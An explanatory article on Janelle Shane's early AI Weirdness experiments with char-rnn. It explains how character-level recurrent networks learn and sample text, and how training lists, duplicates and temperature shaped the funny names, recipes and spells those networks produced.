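# Janelle Shane's early AI Weirdness experiments with char-rnn, 2016–2018

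## What were the experiments, and how did the program work?

AI Weirdness is a blog by Janelle Shane, an American optics researcher, about the odd things that neural networks produce. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Between 2016 and 2018 Shane mostly used small networks that wrote text one character at a time. She trained each one on a single kind of text, such as recipes, cat names, pickup lines, Halloween costumes or spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, and then had it generate more. The networks had no English built in before training, and their output was often very funny.

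### Shane and the blog

Shane ran the experiments as a hobby. She earned her doctorate in electrical engineering at the University of California San Diego and worked on lasers in her day job, according to UC San Diego's *When Artificial Intelligence is Funny* (2017). Recursor.TV's *Janelle Shane and the Art of Neural Network Science* describes her work more precisely as industrial research in optics, biophotonics and beam steering. She had started the blog that is now AI Weirdness on Tumblr as a graduate student, under the name Lewis and Quark. Its early posts showed simulated light inside nanolasers and electron microscope images.

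The idea of machine-written recipes came from Tom Brewe, who posted a set of them on the code-sharing site GitHub as "Do androids dream of cooking?". They were circulating by 12 June 2015, when MetaFilter users discussed them in the thread *YOWL THE COOKIE* (2015). Brewe had used char-rnn, an open-source program then three weeks old. Big Think reprinted one of the recipes, for a pie containing diced sugar and cleaned ice cream.

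Shane's own first attempt followed on 29 February 2016. In *The Silicon Gourmet*, the first AI Weirdness recipe post, she credited Brewe for the inspiration and said that she was no neural network researcher and that free software had made such experiments easy to try. She ran char-rnn on a 2010 MacBook Pro, using a downloaded collection of recipes that later AI Weirdness posts put at about 30,000 examples and 30 megabytes.

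She kept using char-rnn for much of the next two years. By 2018 she had also used torch-rnn, which Ecosyste.ms' *torch-rnn* page describes as a faster reimplementation that needs less memory, and textgenrnn, a Python module for the same kind of work.

### Predicting the next character

Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, released char-rnn on 21 May 2015 together with an essay, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). The user supplies one text file. The program lists every distinct character in it (letters, digits, punctuation marks, the space, the line break) and treats the file as one long sequence of characters. In a list of names, the line break marks where each name ends. The program has no dictionary and does not treat words as units, so the network learns spelling only from the file.

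The network is a recurrent neural network, meaning that it reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary of what it has read to the next step. *Character-level Recurrent Neural Networks in Practice* (2018) calls this summary the hidden state. In symbols,

h_t = f(x_t, h_(t−1))

where x_t is the character at step t, h_(t−1) is the hidden state left over from the step before, and h_t is the new one. Both x_t and h_t are lists of numbers. In the simplest version, which Karpathy sets out in the essay, f multiplies the character and the old state by two tables of weights, adds the results and squashes each sum into the range from −1 to 1:

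h_t = tanh(W_xh x_t + W_hh h_(t−1))

The network uses the same weights at every step, so it can read a text of any length. A third table of weights turns h_t into one score for each distinct character in the file, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

By default, char-rnn uses a more elaborate f called a long short-term memory (LSTM) cell. It adds a second store of numbers, along with learned gates that control when the network writes to the store, reads from it or clears it. This lets the network keep information for many more steps.

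Training means lowering a single number, the loss. At each position in the file, the network gives a probability p to the character that comes next, and the loss there is −log p, using natural logarithms. The loss is close to zero if p is close to 1, and about 4.6 if p is 0.01.

### One training step

Suppose the training set, the text the network learns from, contains the name Otto. For simplicity, the alphabet has only four characters: O, t, o and the line break. The network reads the name from left to right. The probabilities below are invented.

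| Character read | Correct next character | Probability given to it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | t | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| t | t | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| t | o | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| o | line break | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The average loss is 1.15. Blind guessing among four characters would give 1.39, so this imaginary network has already learned a little.

The two middle rows show why the hidden state matters. In both, the network has just read a t, but the correct next character is t in the first and o in the second. The network can distinguish the two cases only because its hidden state differs between them. Karpathy makes the same point with the two l's in "hello".

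Next the program works out how to change the weights. It uses calculus to find the slope of the loss with respect to each character's score, which is the probability minus 1 for the correct character and the probability itself for every other one. If the network gave 0.50 to t, the correct character, after the O, 0.30 to o, and 0.10 each to O and the line break, the slopes are −0.50 for t, +0.30 for o and +0.10 for each of the rest. The score for t should rise and the others should fall, with o's falling the most. The program then uses backpropagation, working backwards through the network from later steps to earlier ones, to find how much each weight contributed to the error. Finally, it changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the four probabilities in the table went up to 0.52, 0.43, 0.28 and 0.22, the average loss would drop from 1.15 to 1.07.

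In practice, the program handles many stretches of text at once. With the default options in *Character RNN from Andrej Karpathy*, a notebook based on the program, each adjustment of the weights averages over 50 stretches of 50 characters, or 2,500 predictions. *RNN Metadata for Mimicking Author Style*, by the independent researcher Gwern, includes a training log from a char-rnn run on the works of seven authors, with an alphabet of 96 characters. The loss began at 4.57, the same as for guessing evenly among 96 characters, and fell to 1.01 after some 16,000 adjustments. This means the probability the network assigned to the right character rose from about 1 in 96 to a geometric average of a little better than 1 in 3.

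To generate text, the program runs the trained network without any correct answers. The network outputs a probability for each possible next character, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, which a setting called temperature can skew. After O, for example, it might draw t half the time and o three times in ten. The drawn character becomes the next input, so it affects everything that follows.

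The writer and programmer Ross Goodwin recalled in a 2016 article that he was underwhelmed at first, because much of Karpathy's sample text looked hardly better than the output of a Markov chain, a far simpler method that counts which character tends to follow each short run of characters. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) made roughly that comparison on two texts, and the recurrent network did modestly better on both. On *War and Peace*, the best recurrent network reached a loss of 1.08, against 1.20 for a well-tuned counting model that looked back 20 characters. On the Linux source code, the losses were 0.84 and 0.89.

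### Epochs, checkpoints and memorisation

During training, char-rnn periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current network from which the user can generate text. The char-rnn documentation gives the example filename "lm_lstm_epoch0.95_2.0681.t7", which means the network had completed 0.95 of an epoch (one full pass through the training set) and its loss was about 2.07. In her first recipe post, Shane used checkpoints to print samples from several stages of the same training run, starting with scattered letters and line breaks.

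The loss in the filename is measured on validation data, a portion of the file (about a twentieth by default) that the program holds back from training. Thomas (2025) explains in *Retro Language Models*, a reconstruction of Karpathy's code, that without held-back text there is no way to check whether the network is learning or merely memorising.

Memorisation means reproducing training examples word for word instead of producing new ones, and the training loss does not penalise it. If Otto is the only name on the list that begins with O, each epoch slightly raises the probability of t after O. If this continued to its limit, the network could write only Otto after an O. It can produce new names only while it still gives other characters some probability, and a long enough run on a short list can remove most of that. A training loss far below the validation loss is a warning sign. In that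 case, Karpathy advises shrinking the network or increasing dropout, and generating from the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, even if it is not the last.

### The paint-colour settings

Shane seldom needed to discuss settings with her readers, but she listed them in a follow-up to her paint-colour experiment on AI Weirdness: char-rnn, 2 layers, 512 neurons, dropout 0.8, 50 epochs. The two layers are recurrent networks stacked so that the first feeds the second, and each has a hidden state of length 512. Two layers and 50 epochs are char-rnn's defaults, but the default hidden state length is 128 and the default dropout is zero.

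Dropout switches off a random portion of the network's internal values at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. In char-rnn, the figure 0.8 is the share to drop, although in some other software of the period it would have been the share to keep. The program's help text says that 0 means no dropout, which would make no sense if the number were the share kept. The LSTM code in *word-rnn*, a variant of char-rnn that works on whole words, also supports this reading, because it passes the number unchanged to the dropout module of Torch, the underlying software library. *Dropout layers*, a page of early documentation for Torch's Python successor, defines that number as the probability of setting a value to zero. So, if Shane reported the option as she typed it, about 410 of the 512 values in a layer's output were switched off at each training step.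 All 512 are active when the program generates text, because dropout applies only in training.

That is a lot of dropout, probably because the list was so small. Karpathy's rule of thumb is that the number of weights in the network and the number of characters in the file should be of the same order of magnitude. He estimates that a network of 2 layers and 512 neurons has roughly 3.5 million weights. Shane's list had 7,700 paint colours, each with a name and three numbers, which comes to only about 230,000 characters even at 30 characters a line. The network therefore had perhaps fifteen times as many weights as characters to learn from, which gave it ample room to memorise the list. Shane's settings fit Karpathy's preferred strategy, which was to build a network on the large side and then try different amounts of dropout.

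### The 65-character window

In the first recipe post, Shane compared the network's memory to a goldfish's, writing that "it can only analyze 65 characters at a time". She explained that by the time it reached the instructions, the recipe's title was no longer in its memory and it had to guess what it was making. Similarly, a commenter on Language Log's *The unreasonable hilarity of recurrent neural networks* (2017) said the program worked with a window of at most tens of characters.

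The number almost certainly refers to the seq_length option, which defaults to 50 and limits how far back the program traces errors during training. Tracing every error back to the start of a 30-megabyte file would be impractical, so char-rnn cuts the text into chunks and runs backpropagation within one chunk at a time. With 65-character chunks, an error in the instructions cannot directly adjust how the network handled a title 200 characters earlier. The program traces an error on the tenth character of a chunk back only to the start of that chunk.

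In the training code that *word-rnn* took from char-rnn, the final hidden state of one chunk becomes the initial state of the next. Thomas describes the same arrangement in the reconstruction, where the values carry over and only the tracing of errors restarts. When the program generates text, it uses no window. It keeps the current hidden state and the last character, and the code does not clear the state after 65 steps.

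The limit applies to what training can directly teach, and a network can sometimes get past it. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei trained with chunks of 100 characters and still found a cell that kept track of being inside a quotation for about 230 characters. They guessed that the cell had learned to do this on shorter quotations and that the ability then carried over to longer ones.

Shane's description of what happened to the recipes may still be right. A network needs only a single on-off signal to track whether a quotation is open, and short quotations give it plenty of practice. Keeping track of a pear tart through a long list of ingredients requires much more information, and with 65-character chunks, a single correction to the network seldom covered both a recipe's title and its instructions. This problem hardly arises for most of her later lists, because a paint colour or a cat's name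 fits easily within 65 characters.

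## Where did the training lists come from, and how did they shape the results?

Because a char-rnn network learns only from its training set, finding a long enough list was often the hard part of an experiment. Shane downloaded or scraped some lists herself and received others ready-made, each from a single reader or organisation. She crowdsourced a few by having many readers type entries into an online form. In the AI Weirdness post *A neural network will write your D&D character bio*, she also distinguishes the lists that readers sent her from the ones they helped her build.

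| Origin | List | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded by Shane | Recipes, from a collection by David Shields | about 30,000 |
| Scraped by Shane | Pickup lines | not stated |
| Sent by one reader | Dungeons & Dragons spells (Jo Scott) | more than 1,300 |
| Sent by one reader | Dungeons & Dragons monsters (Colin Fredricks) | 2,205 |
| Sent by a cat rescue and a reader | Cat names | several thousand |
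| Crowdsourced | Halloween costumes, 2017 | more than 4,500 |
| Crowdsourced | Halloween costumes, 2018 | 7,182 |
| Crowdsourced | Halloween costumes, 2025 | 8,362 |
| Crowdsourced | Dungeons & Dragons characters | 20,908 |
| Crowdsourced | Opening lines of novels | 10,096 |

The first recipe post on AI Weirdness credits Shields, and a 2017 post, *The neural network is more of a foodie than you are*, gives the size of the collection. The pickup lines were the least pleasant to gather. Smithsonian magazine's *This Artificial Neural Network Generates Absurd Pickup Lines* reports that Shane found most of them obscene, aggressive or insulting.

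### Cat names, and a run on the wrong list

In June 2017 the AFK Cat Rescue of Huntsville, Alabama, asked Shane for help naming its kittens. She had the several hundred names the rescue had used, plus several thousand names of cats registered in Toronto, obtained through a Tumblr user. Then, as she tells it in the AI Weirdness post *Neural networks + Kittens = !!!*, she accidentally started char-rnn on the wrong file. A reader called Thomas Pugh had sent her that file, which contained the names of characters from Tolkien, George R. R. Martin, C. S. Lewis, Robert E. Howard and Terry Pratchett.

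Shane didn't notice at first that she had trained the network on the wrong list. Early samples such as "Mumhan", "Tygrar" and "Aarla" looked like fair progress towards cat names. She grew suspicious only when the names began to include surnames and titles, such as "Lord Magian", "Belis Goodbrook" and "Haldir of the Saleword Barga". The cat rescue still used one of the names, calling a kitten Parihen the Thawk. When trained on the correct list, the network repeated "Hurter", "Hurler", "Hunty" and "Hurty" for a while, then produced "Jexley Pickle", "Snox Boops" and "Mr Gruffles".

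The mistake was in effect a rough controlled experiment, since the program stayed the same and the list changed. It also shows that the differences between lists may not appear until late in training. At an early checkpoint, the network has learned little more than which letters tend to appear together, and those patterns differ much less between the cat and wizard lists than the use of "Lord" or "Mr" does.

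### Halloween 2017

Shane could not find a big enough list of Halloween costumes, so in 2017 she asked her readers for one. They sent about 4,500 entries, including 42 witches, 32 ghosts and 30 pirates. About 300 had "sexy" in the name, including 17 sexy nurses, a sexy anglerfish and a sexy Dvorak keyboard. Shane trained char-rnn on the whole list, unedited, and published samples it generated during training on AI Weirdness. Training took about ten minutes, according to Business Insider's *A scientist trained AI to come up with Halloween costume ideas*.

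Nine of the 14 lines in the first sample contain the word "sexy", including "Sexy Purbie Lampire", "Sexy Por Man" and "Sexy Cot". Hardly anything else is spelled correctly except short words like "cat" and "the".

Shane's explanation was that on a list this varied, the network learns the most common words first. This follows from how training works, because each epoch gave the program roughly 300 chances to raise the probability of an x after "Se", but only about 42 to improve its spelling of "witch" and just one to learn a costume that a single reader had thought of. She had noticed the same thing with the pickup lines. She told Engadget, in *This neural network generates weird and adorable pickup lines* (2017), that the only reliable words were ones that occurred several times.

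The frequency of "sexy" in the training list can't fully explain the output, though. Only about one costume in 15 used the word, so a network that matched the list would have produced it about once in those 14 lines. Perhaps the half-trained network overestimated how common the word was, or a low temperature favoured the likeliest opening, or Shane picked an especially silly stretch of output. She gives no temperature for this run, so these explanations are hard to separate.

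At the next checkpoint, the network was writing "Sexy The Hirler" and "Frankenstein's Denter", along with so many repetitions of "sexy nurse" that Shane cut them from the post. Seventeen identical entries gave the network seventeen chances per epoch to learn the same string, so it could reproduce that costume name correctly while still misspelling most of the others.

By the third check, the output had improved far more than Shane expected. The network was now combining words from different costumes into names such as "Punk Tree", "Disco Monster", "Snape Scarecrow" and "Strawberry shark". Costume names work unusually well when recombined because many consist of two words, the first modifying the second, and almost any noun will do in either place. A name like "Panda Clam" still describes a costume someone could wear, whereas a recipe assembled the same way is inedible.

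Other results kept part of a well-known costume's name and replaced the rest, as in "Statue of pizza" and "Bill of Liberty". Shane told Business Insider that "Shark Knight" was probably also a guess rather than a reference to *The Dark Knight*.

Two contributors had an outsized effect. One had sent about 50 puns on the name of Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a justice of the US Supreme Court, including Ruth Tater Ginsberg and Rock Paper Ginsberg, which made Ginsburg more common on the list than witches. Because the puns varied the beginning of the name and mostly kept the end, they gave the network about 50 examples of "Ginsburg" following something unexpected, and it produced "Skeleton Ginsburg" and "A winged boxer Ginsburg".

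Another contributor had pasted in a costume shop's inventory, with entries like "Mens Deluxe IT Costume - Size Standard". Shane blamed the inventory for generic results such as "Sports costume" and "Sexy scare costume".

### The costume list in 2018 and 2025

The submission form stayed open, and by October 2018 the list had grown to 7,182 costumes. Shane used it for a New York Times article, which the blogger Jonathan Low reposted as *What Happens When An Algorithm Interprets Your Halloween Costume* (2018). This time she used the program textgenrnn. After one epoch it produced "Ghanedastein" and "Vatand hampire", and by epoch 11 "Cat Witch", "King Dog" and "Sexy Beta Marx". "Sexy" was again one of the first words the network spelled reliably. The effect therefore did not depend on char-rnn, although this was hardly an independent test. "Ruth Bader Hat Guy" appeared in the output, which suggests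 that the new list still included the old one.

The article also describes the network getting better at copying costumes outright as training went on. Shane explains this by pointing out that an exact copy is a perfect imitation. The network wrote "Pink Panther" more often than "Black Panther", even though the film *Black Panther* was one of that year's hits.

In 2025 Shane returned to char-rnn, running a larger version on a newer laptop, but she could not tell whether the extra size helped. In her AI Weirdness post she says she used the nearly 4,500 costumes from 2017, but in the next post she describes the list as the 2018 collection of more than 7,100. Either way, the list was several years older than *KPop Demon Hunters*, a 2025 animated film that she expected to see a lot of that Halloween. When she gave the network the letters "Kpop " to continue, it produced "Kpop Dog", "Kpop Bader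 Ginsburg" and "Kpop and the man and a bus".

Shane then asked readers for newer costumes, which brought the list to 8,362 entries, or about 5,730 without exact duplicates. She trained the network again, but the completions were no better: "Kpop dumpster", "Kpop Egg", "Kpop and the American cheese".

This time the film was on the list, but in a form the network could not use. Readers had mostly entered its characters by name, with nothing to connect them to the title. The title appeared once, as "K-Pop Demon Hunters". Char-rnn treats "P" and "p" as unrelated symbols, so "K-Pop" and "Kpop" are far less similar for the network than for a reader. It had no example of what follows "Kpop ", so it used what generally follows the first word of a costume name.

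The list still included the Ginsburg costumes. Shane now put them at more than 60, all from one person, and reported that a lot of the output was variations on the name, such as "Smurfy Ginsburg" and "Ruth Bader Pants". Removing exact duplicates would make this worse, because 42 identical witch entries would shrink to one while the Ginsburg puns, which are all different, would remain. Shane does not say which version of the list she trained on.

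Duplicates also weaken the usual check for memorisation, which is to measure the loss on held-back text. Nearly a third of the entries on the 2025 list repeat another entry, so many held-back costumes would also appear in the training text. A network that had only memorised those costumes would still score well on them.

Shane gives 3,173 distinct costumes for the 2018 list and about 5,730 for the 2025 one. That is an increase of more than 2,500, but the full list grew by only about 1,200 entries. She may have counted duplicates differently the second time, for example by treating "Witch" and "witch" as separate costumes.

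### Spells: 365 names and 1,300

Shane's clearest demonstration of the effect of list size came from Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy role-playing game with long lists of named spells. Her first spell list had only 365 names. According to AI Weirdness' *New D&D magic spells, designed by neural network*, the network was soon reproducing it word for word and in the original order. It could learn the order because char-rnn treats the whole list as one long sequence. To get new spells, including "Barking Sphere" and "Gland Growth", Shane had to raise the temperature until the network made mistakes, then throw most of the results away.

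Jo Scott, a reader, then sent her more than 1,300 spells from the game's fourth edition. Scott was playing a character who wanted to build a spellcasting golem, and hoped for stranger spells to give it. In AI Weirdness' *A neural network learns to create better D&D spells*, Shane printed unfiltered output from networks trained on each list. These are the first eight lines of each sample:

| 365 spells | More than 1,300 spells |
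|---|---|
| Wome on frr | Curse Word |
| Eser Wold | Crackling claus |
| Sereisk | Tidal treket |
| Lelent Warder | Swirk with |
| Cleater Secfen | Wall of Storm |
| Spiritul Plage | Acter Lor distertion |
| Arawen | Glib ton |
| Speak with Alanc | Grasping Mane |

In the full samples, one of the 23 lines from the network trained on the small list consists entirely of English words ("Cloud"). For the network trained on the large list, nine of 24 do, or ten if "Bund Wind" counts. Shane thinks the second network could work out better rules because it had many more examples of the words and letter combinations in spell names.

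Shane is probably right that the longer list helped, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. The sample from the small list comes from a network that had gone through it 30 times. The post does not give the number of passes for the large list. Even if that was also 30, the second network would have had much more training, because a longer list means more weight adjustments per pass. If a spell name averages 15 characters and Shane used char-rnn's default batch settings, the small list provides about two adjustments per pass, or some 60 in all, and the large one nearly eight, or more than 230.

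Sixty adjustments is very few, which might explain why char-rnn was still producing names like "Sereisk" from a list it could have memorized. The small-list sample would then show a network that had not finished learning to spell, rather than one that had too few examples to learn from.

The fourth-edition names may also be more repetitive than the earlier ones, and some of the well-spelled lines could be copied from the training list. A cleaner test would be to draw 365 names at random from Scott's list, train the network on them for the same number of adjustments as on the full list, and count how many correctly spelled results were new.

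After training on the larger list, the network also kept writing about someone called Dave, as in "Charm of the dave" and "Hail to the Dave". Frequency in the list does not obviously explain this. Shane says the network invented the name, and she does not explain why it appeared so often.

### Opening lines of novels

A few hundred examples were also too few for char-rnn to learn to write sentences. In the autumn of 2017, Shane trained it on famous first lines of novels to help people taking part in National Novel Writing Month. The network again resorted to memorising. Electric Literature's *Help A Confused Artificial Intelligence Learn to Write the Perfect First Line* quotes her comparing this to cramming for a test.

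One result, reprinted in TNW's *Novel approach to AI wages war on writer's block* (2017), mostly repeats phrases from the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. It contains "it was the season of Light" four times and "it was the season of Darkness" three times. Dickens's sentence keeps repeating "it was the", which has several continuations that soon lead back to the same phrase. A network that has learned the sentence slightly wrong can therefore loop through it for a long time. Elsewhere the network joined pieces of different books, so that a dark and stormy night led to a silver-backed gorilla.

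Shane asked readers for more lines and had almost 800 within hours. Smithsonian magazine's *This Neural Network Can (Maybe) Start a Novel Better Than You* put the total at 11,135 two days before the end of November. Some lines were by published novelists such as Terry Pratchett and Stephen King, and others were by the contributors themselves. The list she eventually used had 10,096 unique lines, and she trained torch-rnn on it instead of char-rnn.

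The network went from copying Dickens to producing sentences like "I was the bad door thereby the edge had a can." Shane's favourite was "I am forced to write to my neighbors about the beast", which she included in AI Weirdness' *Ten new applications for neural networks* (2017), her own selection from the year. That sentence was not typical. Looking back on AI Weirdness, she wrote that the network had struggled to produce more than a few words at a time.

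A single prank distorted the opening lines more than the Ginsburg puns had distorted the costumes. Someone had submitted an opening line that repeated the word "sand" 2,000 times, and Shane did not find it until after training. She published 140,000 words of output, of which 37,000 were "sand", according to her note quoted in *Why I love National Novel Generation Month* (Daly, 2017).

If the average opening line was 15 words long, the prank made up little more than one per cent of the training set, yet it accounted for 26 per cent of the output. This is probably because each generated word becomes part of the input for the next. In the prank entry, "sand" is followed by another "sand" 1,999 times out of 2,000, so once the program had written the word a few times in a row, it was very likely to write it again. If each run was about as long as the original, fewer than 20 runs would produce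 all 37,000 instances of the word. Checking for duplicates would not have caught the entry, since it was unique.

### Characters and monsters

The opening-lines list was nearly eight times as long as Scott's spell list, but it produced less coherent results. The number of entries evidently matters less than how similar they are.

Over several months, readers entered 20,908 Dungeons & Dragons characters, giving each a name, a race (such as elf or dwarf) and a class (such as wizard or fighter). The characters included a penguin, a fey corgi and a sentient bucket. In the AI Weirdness post *D&D character names*, Shane judged that the network's names suited their races and classes at least as often as the readers' names did. That was not a high standard, since readers had named 12 characters Tim, and she gives no count to support her judgment.

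Results such as "Liandra - Elf Wizard" and "Spullbeard - Dwarf Fighter" show why this format worked. The common races and classes recur throughout the training list, so the network had many examples of their spelling. The names vary, but a fantasy name doesn't have to be a real word, so a misspelling looks like another name. Mistakes were noticeable in the race and class fields, where they produced the "Human Dogminer" and the "half-alf paladin".

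The monster names also had a fixed format. Fredricks had taken them from a second-edition monster manual, as Shane explains in EEJournal's *Dungeons and Dragons creatures generated by neural network* (2019). The network learned to put the general type first, followed by a comma, as in "Unicorn, Fumble" and "Beeple, Desert". Dragons made up 118 of the 2,205 entries, about five per cent, and Shane gave this as the reason the network generated so many new dragons. The Mary Sue's *A Neural Network Gifts Us With New Dungeons & Dragons Creatures* singled out "Dragon, Curple Lard" as a favorite.

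Readers later sent more than 2,430 character biographies, which had no common format and were sometimes thousands of words long. The networks did far worse on these.

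## What did changing the temperature do?

Temperature, which Shane often called the creativity setting, is a number the user sets when a trained network generates text. A low temperature favours the most likely next character, and a high one makes unlikely characters appear more often. Changing it does not alter the network's weights, which hold what it learned in training.

### The formula

Temperature divides the network's score for each character before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

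p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score for character i, T is the temperature, and p_i is the probability of drawing that character next. The function exp(x) is e to the power x, and Σ_j adds up the results for every character j in the alphabet, so that the probabilities sum to 1. When T is 1, this is the ordinary softmax. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring character approaches 1, and as T grows without limit, every character becomes equally likely (Batra, 2025, *Temperature Scaling in Softmax*). The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* describes the same calculation for today's language models, which choose among words and pieces of words.

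According to its documentation, *char-rnn* divides the log probabilities by T, not the raw scores. The result is the same because a character's log probability is its score minus a constant that all the characters share, and the constant cancels out. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and then dividing by the total, which is easier to work out by hand. Stewart (2016) points out in *Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs* that a temperature of 0.5 therefore means squaring the probabilities. The ranking of the characters stays the same at every temperature.

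In Hyperallergic's *From Farty Red to Le Cute White*, Shane gave the example of the letter after "Bl" in a list of paint colours. She said the network would probably write "Blue" or "Black", but at a higher temperature it might pick an o and end up with "Blood" or "Blobby". She gave no probabilities, so the ones below are illustrative and cover only the letters u, a and o.

| Letter after "Bl" | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
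|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.883 | 0.70 | 0.536 |
| a | 0.113 | 0.25 | 0.320 |
| o | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.143 |

To get the T = 0.5 column, square 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, which gives 0.49, 0.0625 and 0.0025, then divide each square by their sum, 0.555. The 0.70 becomes 0.883. The chance of an o drops from 1 in 20 at T = 1 to about 1 in 220 at T = 0.5, and rises to 1 in 7 at T = 2.

A modest change in temperature can make a large difference to a whole name, because the program draws each character separately and the differences compound. If the most likely character has a probability of 0.70 at each of ten steps, the chance of drawing the most likely one every time is about 3 per cent. That chance rises to 29 per cent if the probability is 0.883, and falls to 0.2 per cent if it is 0.536.

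Popular accounts tended to simplify this. *Odd, funny and scary words by a machine* (Axios, 2018) gives an example in which the letter after a c has an 80 per cent chance of being h and a 20 per cent chance of being e, and says the network picks h unless someone turns the creativity up. That is true only when the temperature is near zero. At a temperature of 1, the program would pick e one time in five, and even at 0.5 it would do so about one time in 17.

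### Checking on the paint colours

Shane sampled char-rnn at both ends of the temperature range in her paint-colour experiment of May 2017. She trained it on about 7,700 Sherwin-Williams colours, each with its name and its RGB values, which are numbers from 0 to 255 for the amounts of red, green and blue. During training she sampled the network at the lowest-creativity setting to see "what it has learned for sure", as she wrote in AI Weirdness' *New paint colors invented by neural network*.

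By the first checkpoint, the network had learned to write valid RGB values, but the names looked like attempts to combine "brown", "blue" and "grey". At the second checkpoint, it could spell "green" and "gray" but didn't match them to the right colours. UC San Diego gives "Caae Brae" and "Saae Ble" as early examples, followed by "Sole Gray" and "Conk Green", and then "Navel Tan", "Horble Gray" and "Hurky White".

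Training changed the network's weights from one checkpoint to the next, while the creativity setting changed only how Shane drew text from each checkpoint. UC San Diego confuses the two when it describes her as training the network to be increasingly creative. She tried several values of the setting, and the most creative one eventually produced gibberish, according to Gizmodo's *The First AI-Generated Paint Names Include ‘Homestar Brown’ and ‘Stanky Bean’*.

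Sampling at a low temperature is a sensible way to check on training, since it removes most of the accidental misspellings, but it understates the variety of what the network has learned. Stewart gives the example of someone who, when asked what day it is, answers "I don't know" 30 per cent of the time and names each of the seven days 10 per cent of the time. A network that had learned these proportions perfectly would name a day in 70 per cent of its answers at T = 1, but in only 44 per cent at T = 0.5. Squaring the probabilities favours one common answer over many rarer ones, even when the rarer ones together are more common. In the same way, a paint network that had learned hundreds of unusual words could still write mostly "gray" at the lowest setting.

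### Why the names and colours did not match

At the end of training, the network was still producing an "Ice Gray" that was mustard yellow and a "Ferry Purple" that was brown. Shane told The Atlantic (Meyer, 2017) that the network processed the colours one digit at a time and had no concept of colour space. The loss doesn't measure how far a number is from the correct one. If the correct value is 197, then 297 and 198 each have one wrong character, although 297 is an impossible value and nobody would notice the difference between 197 and 198.

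The names were also hard to learn from. In *With names like Burf Pink and Bank Butt, a paint algorithm fails*, Furness quotes Shane's explanation that a word rarely appeared twice on the list, so the network had little chance to learn that a geranium is a flower that's often red or pink. But it could learn letter patterns from the whole list, which is how it made up pronounceable words like "Hurky".

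It is unclear how many names the list had. Shane's follow-up on AI Weirdness links to a Sherwin-Williams PDF as the source of the 7,700 colours, but *Using machine learning to name colors*, an attempt to improve on her results, found only about 1,500 named colours in the data. Its author thought either number was far too small for learning anything meaningful about English. The lower figure would make the list only about a fifth as long, and so easier to memorise.

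Temperature was also part of the problem. In the AI Weirdness follow-up, Shane reports that she had set it "pretty high" and that lowering it very slightly improved the results a lot. The names matched their colours better. The output also moved gradually from greens to browns to blues to yellows, as the original list must have done, and eventually covered the whole rainbow instead of staying mostly beige.

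Less randomness gave a wider range of colours, probably because a gradient extends over many lines and the network can continue one only if the colours it has just written are in order. A single bad draw can break the sequence. In an invented example, 190 190 190 is a light grey, but if the program leaves out the last 1, it gets 190 190 90, a dull yellow. That yellow then becomes part of the input for the next colour. Shane's account implies that she sampled the same trained network both times. If so, the network had already learned the gradients when she sampled it at the higher temperature.

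She gives neither temperature, and she judged the improvement by eye. Still, the direction of the change is what the formula would predict.

### Other colour scales and a longer list

Readers suggested that RGB was the wrong way to represent colour because it corresponds poorly to human vision. Shane tried two alternatives with the same list and network settings. HSV uses hue, saturation (how intense the colour is) and value (how bright it is). LAB uses lightness, a scale from green to red, and a scale from blue to yellow.

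Neither made much difference as far as she could tell, and the names were bad in all three versions. To her surprise, RGB reproduced the gradients best, and she wondered whether it was more robust to the randomness that temperature introduces. She seems to have trained one network for each scale, so RGB's advantage could easily be chance.

HSV should have had an advantage, because a single number represents the hue and the network would only have to connect "blue" with a few ranges of that number. But it still had to learn those ranges as strings of digits. Changing the colour scale also could not help with words that occurred only once, and too few names were repeated.

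A new list of colours did help. A blog reader had combined paint colours from other companies, including Behr and Benjamin Moore, with colours that people had named in a large survey by the web comic XKCD. Almost every generated name was now a plausible match for its colour, even if no paint company would have used it. Hyperallergic liked the names "jeurici rain" and "tune dream". Shane concluded that more data was the solution.

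More data probably helped, but the reader had also put all the names in lower case. On a list with capitals, char-rnn has to learn "Green" and "green" separately, so removing the capitals gives it more examples of the same word. The kind of name may also have changed. People naming colours in a survey aren't selling paint, and they probably use plain words like "green" more often than a paint company does, which would give the network more examples of the words that identify a colour. Training on the original Sherwin-Williams list in lower case would have shown how much of the improvement came from removing the capitals.

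### Forcing mistakes in the spell list

When Shane trained the network on 365 Dungeons & Dragons spells, it memorised the list and reproduced it. She therefore set the temperature to what AI Weirdness calls "a really high value", so that the program would sometimes pick a wrong letter and the network would have to recover from it.

"Hold Mouse" matches the real spell Hold Monster as far as "Hold Mo", then differs at the u but still ends in an English word. "Moss Healing Word" is Mass Healing Word with one letter changed, and the network generated the rest of the name correctly. "Barking Sphere" may have started as Barkskin and ended as one of the game's several sphere spells. In other cases the network did not return to real words after an error, as in "Finger of Enftebtemang".

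Shane doesn't say what the high value was. Char-rnn's documentation gives a range from just above 0 up to 1, with 1 as the default, but the formula also works above 1, and a network that has thoroughly memorised its list may need a higher value to depart from it often. Suppose the network gives the correct next character a probability of 0.99 and divides the other 0.01 evenly among 50 wrong ones. At T = 1, it would reproduce a 15-character spell name intact 86 per cent of the time. At T = 1.5 that falls to 9 per cent, and at T = 2 to about one time in 3,000.

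The useful range is therefore narrow. The high temperature doesn't favour any particular kind of mistake. When the 50 wrong characters are equally unlikely, a bracket or a stray capital is as likely as a vowel that would make a new word. This fits with what Shane later wrote on AI Weirdness, where she recalled struggling to find a balance between copied spells and completely made-up words.

### Biographies without an end

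No temperature worked well for the 2,430 character biographies on which Shane trained textgenrnn in November 2018. She began at 0.2, and the output, which was published on AI Weirdness, was one very long sentence that kept repeating "the constant" and "the crew of the constant".

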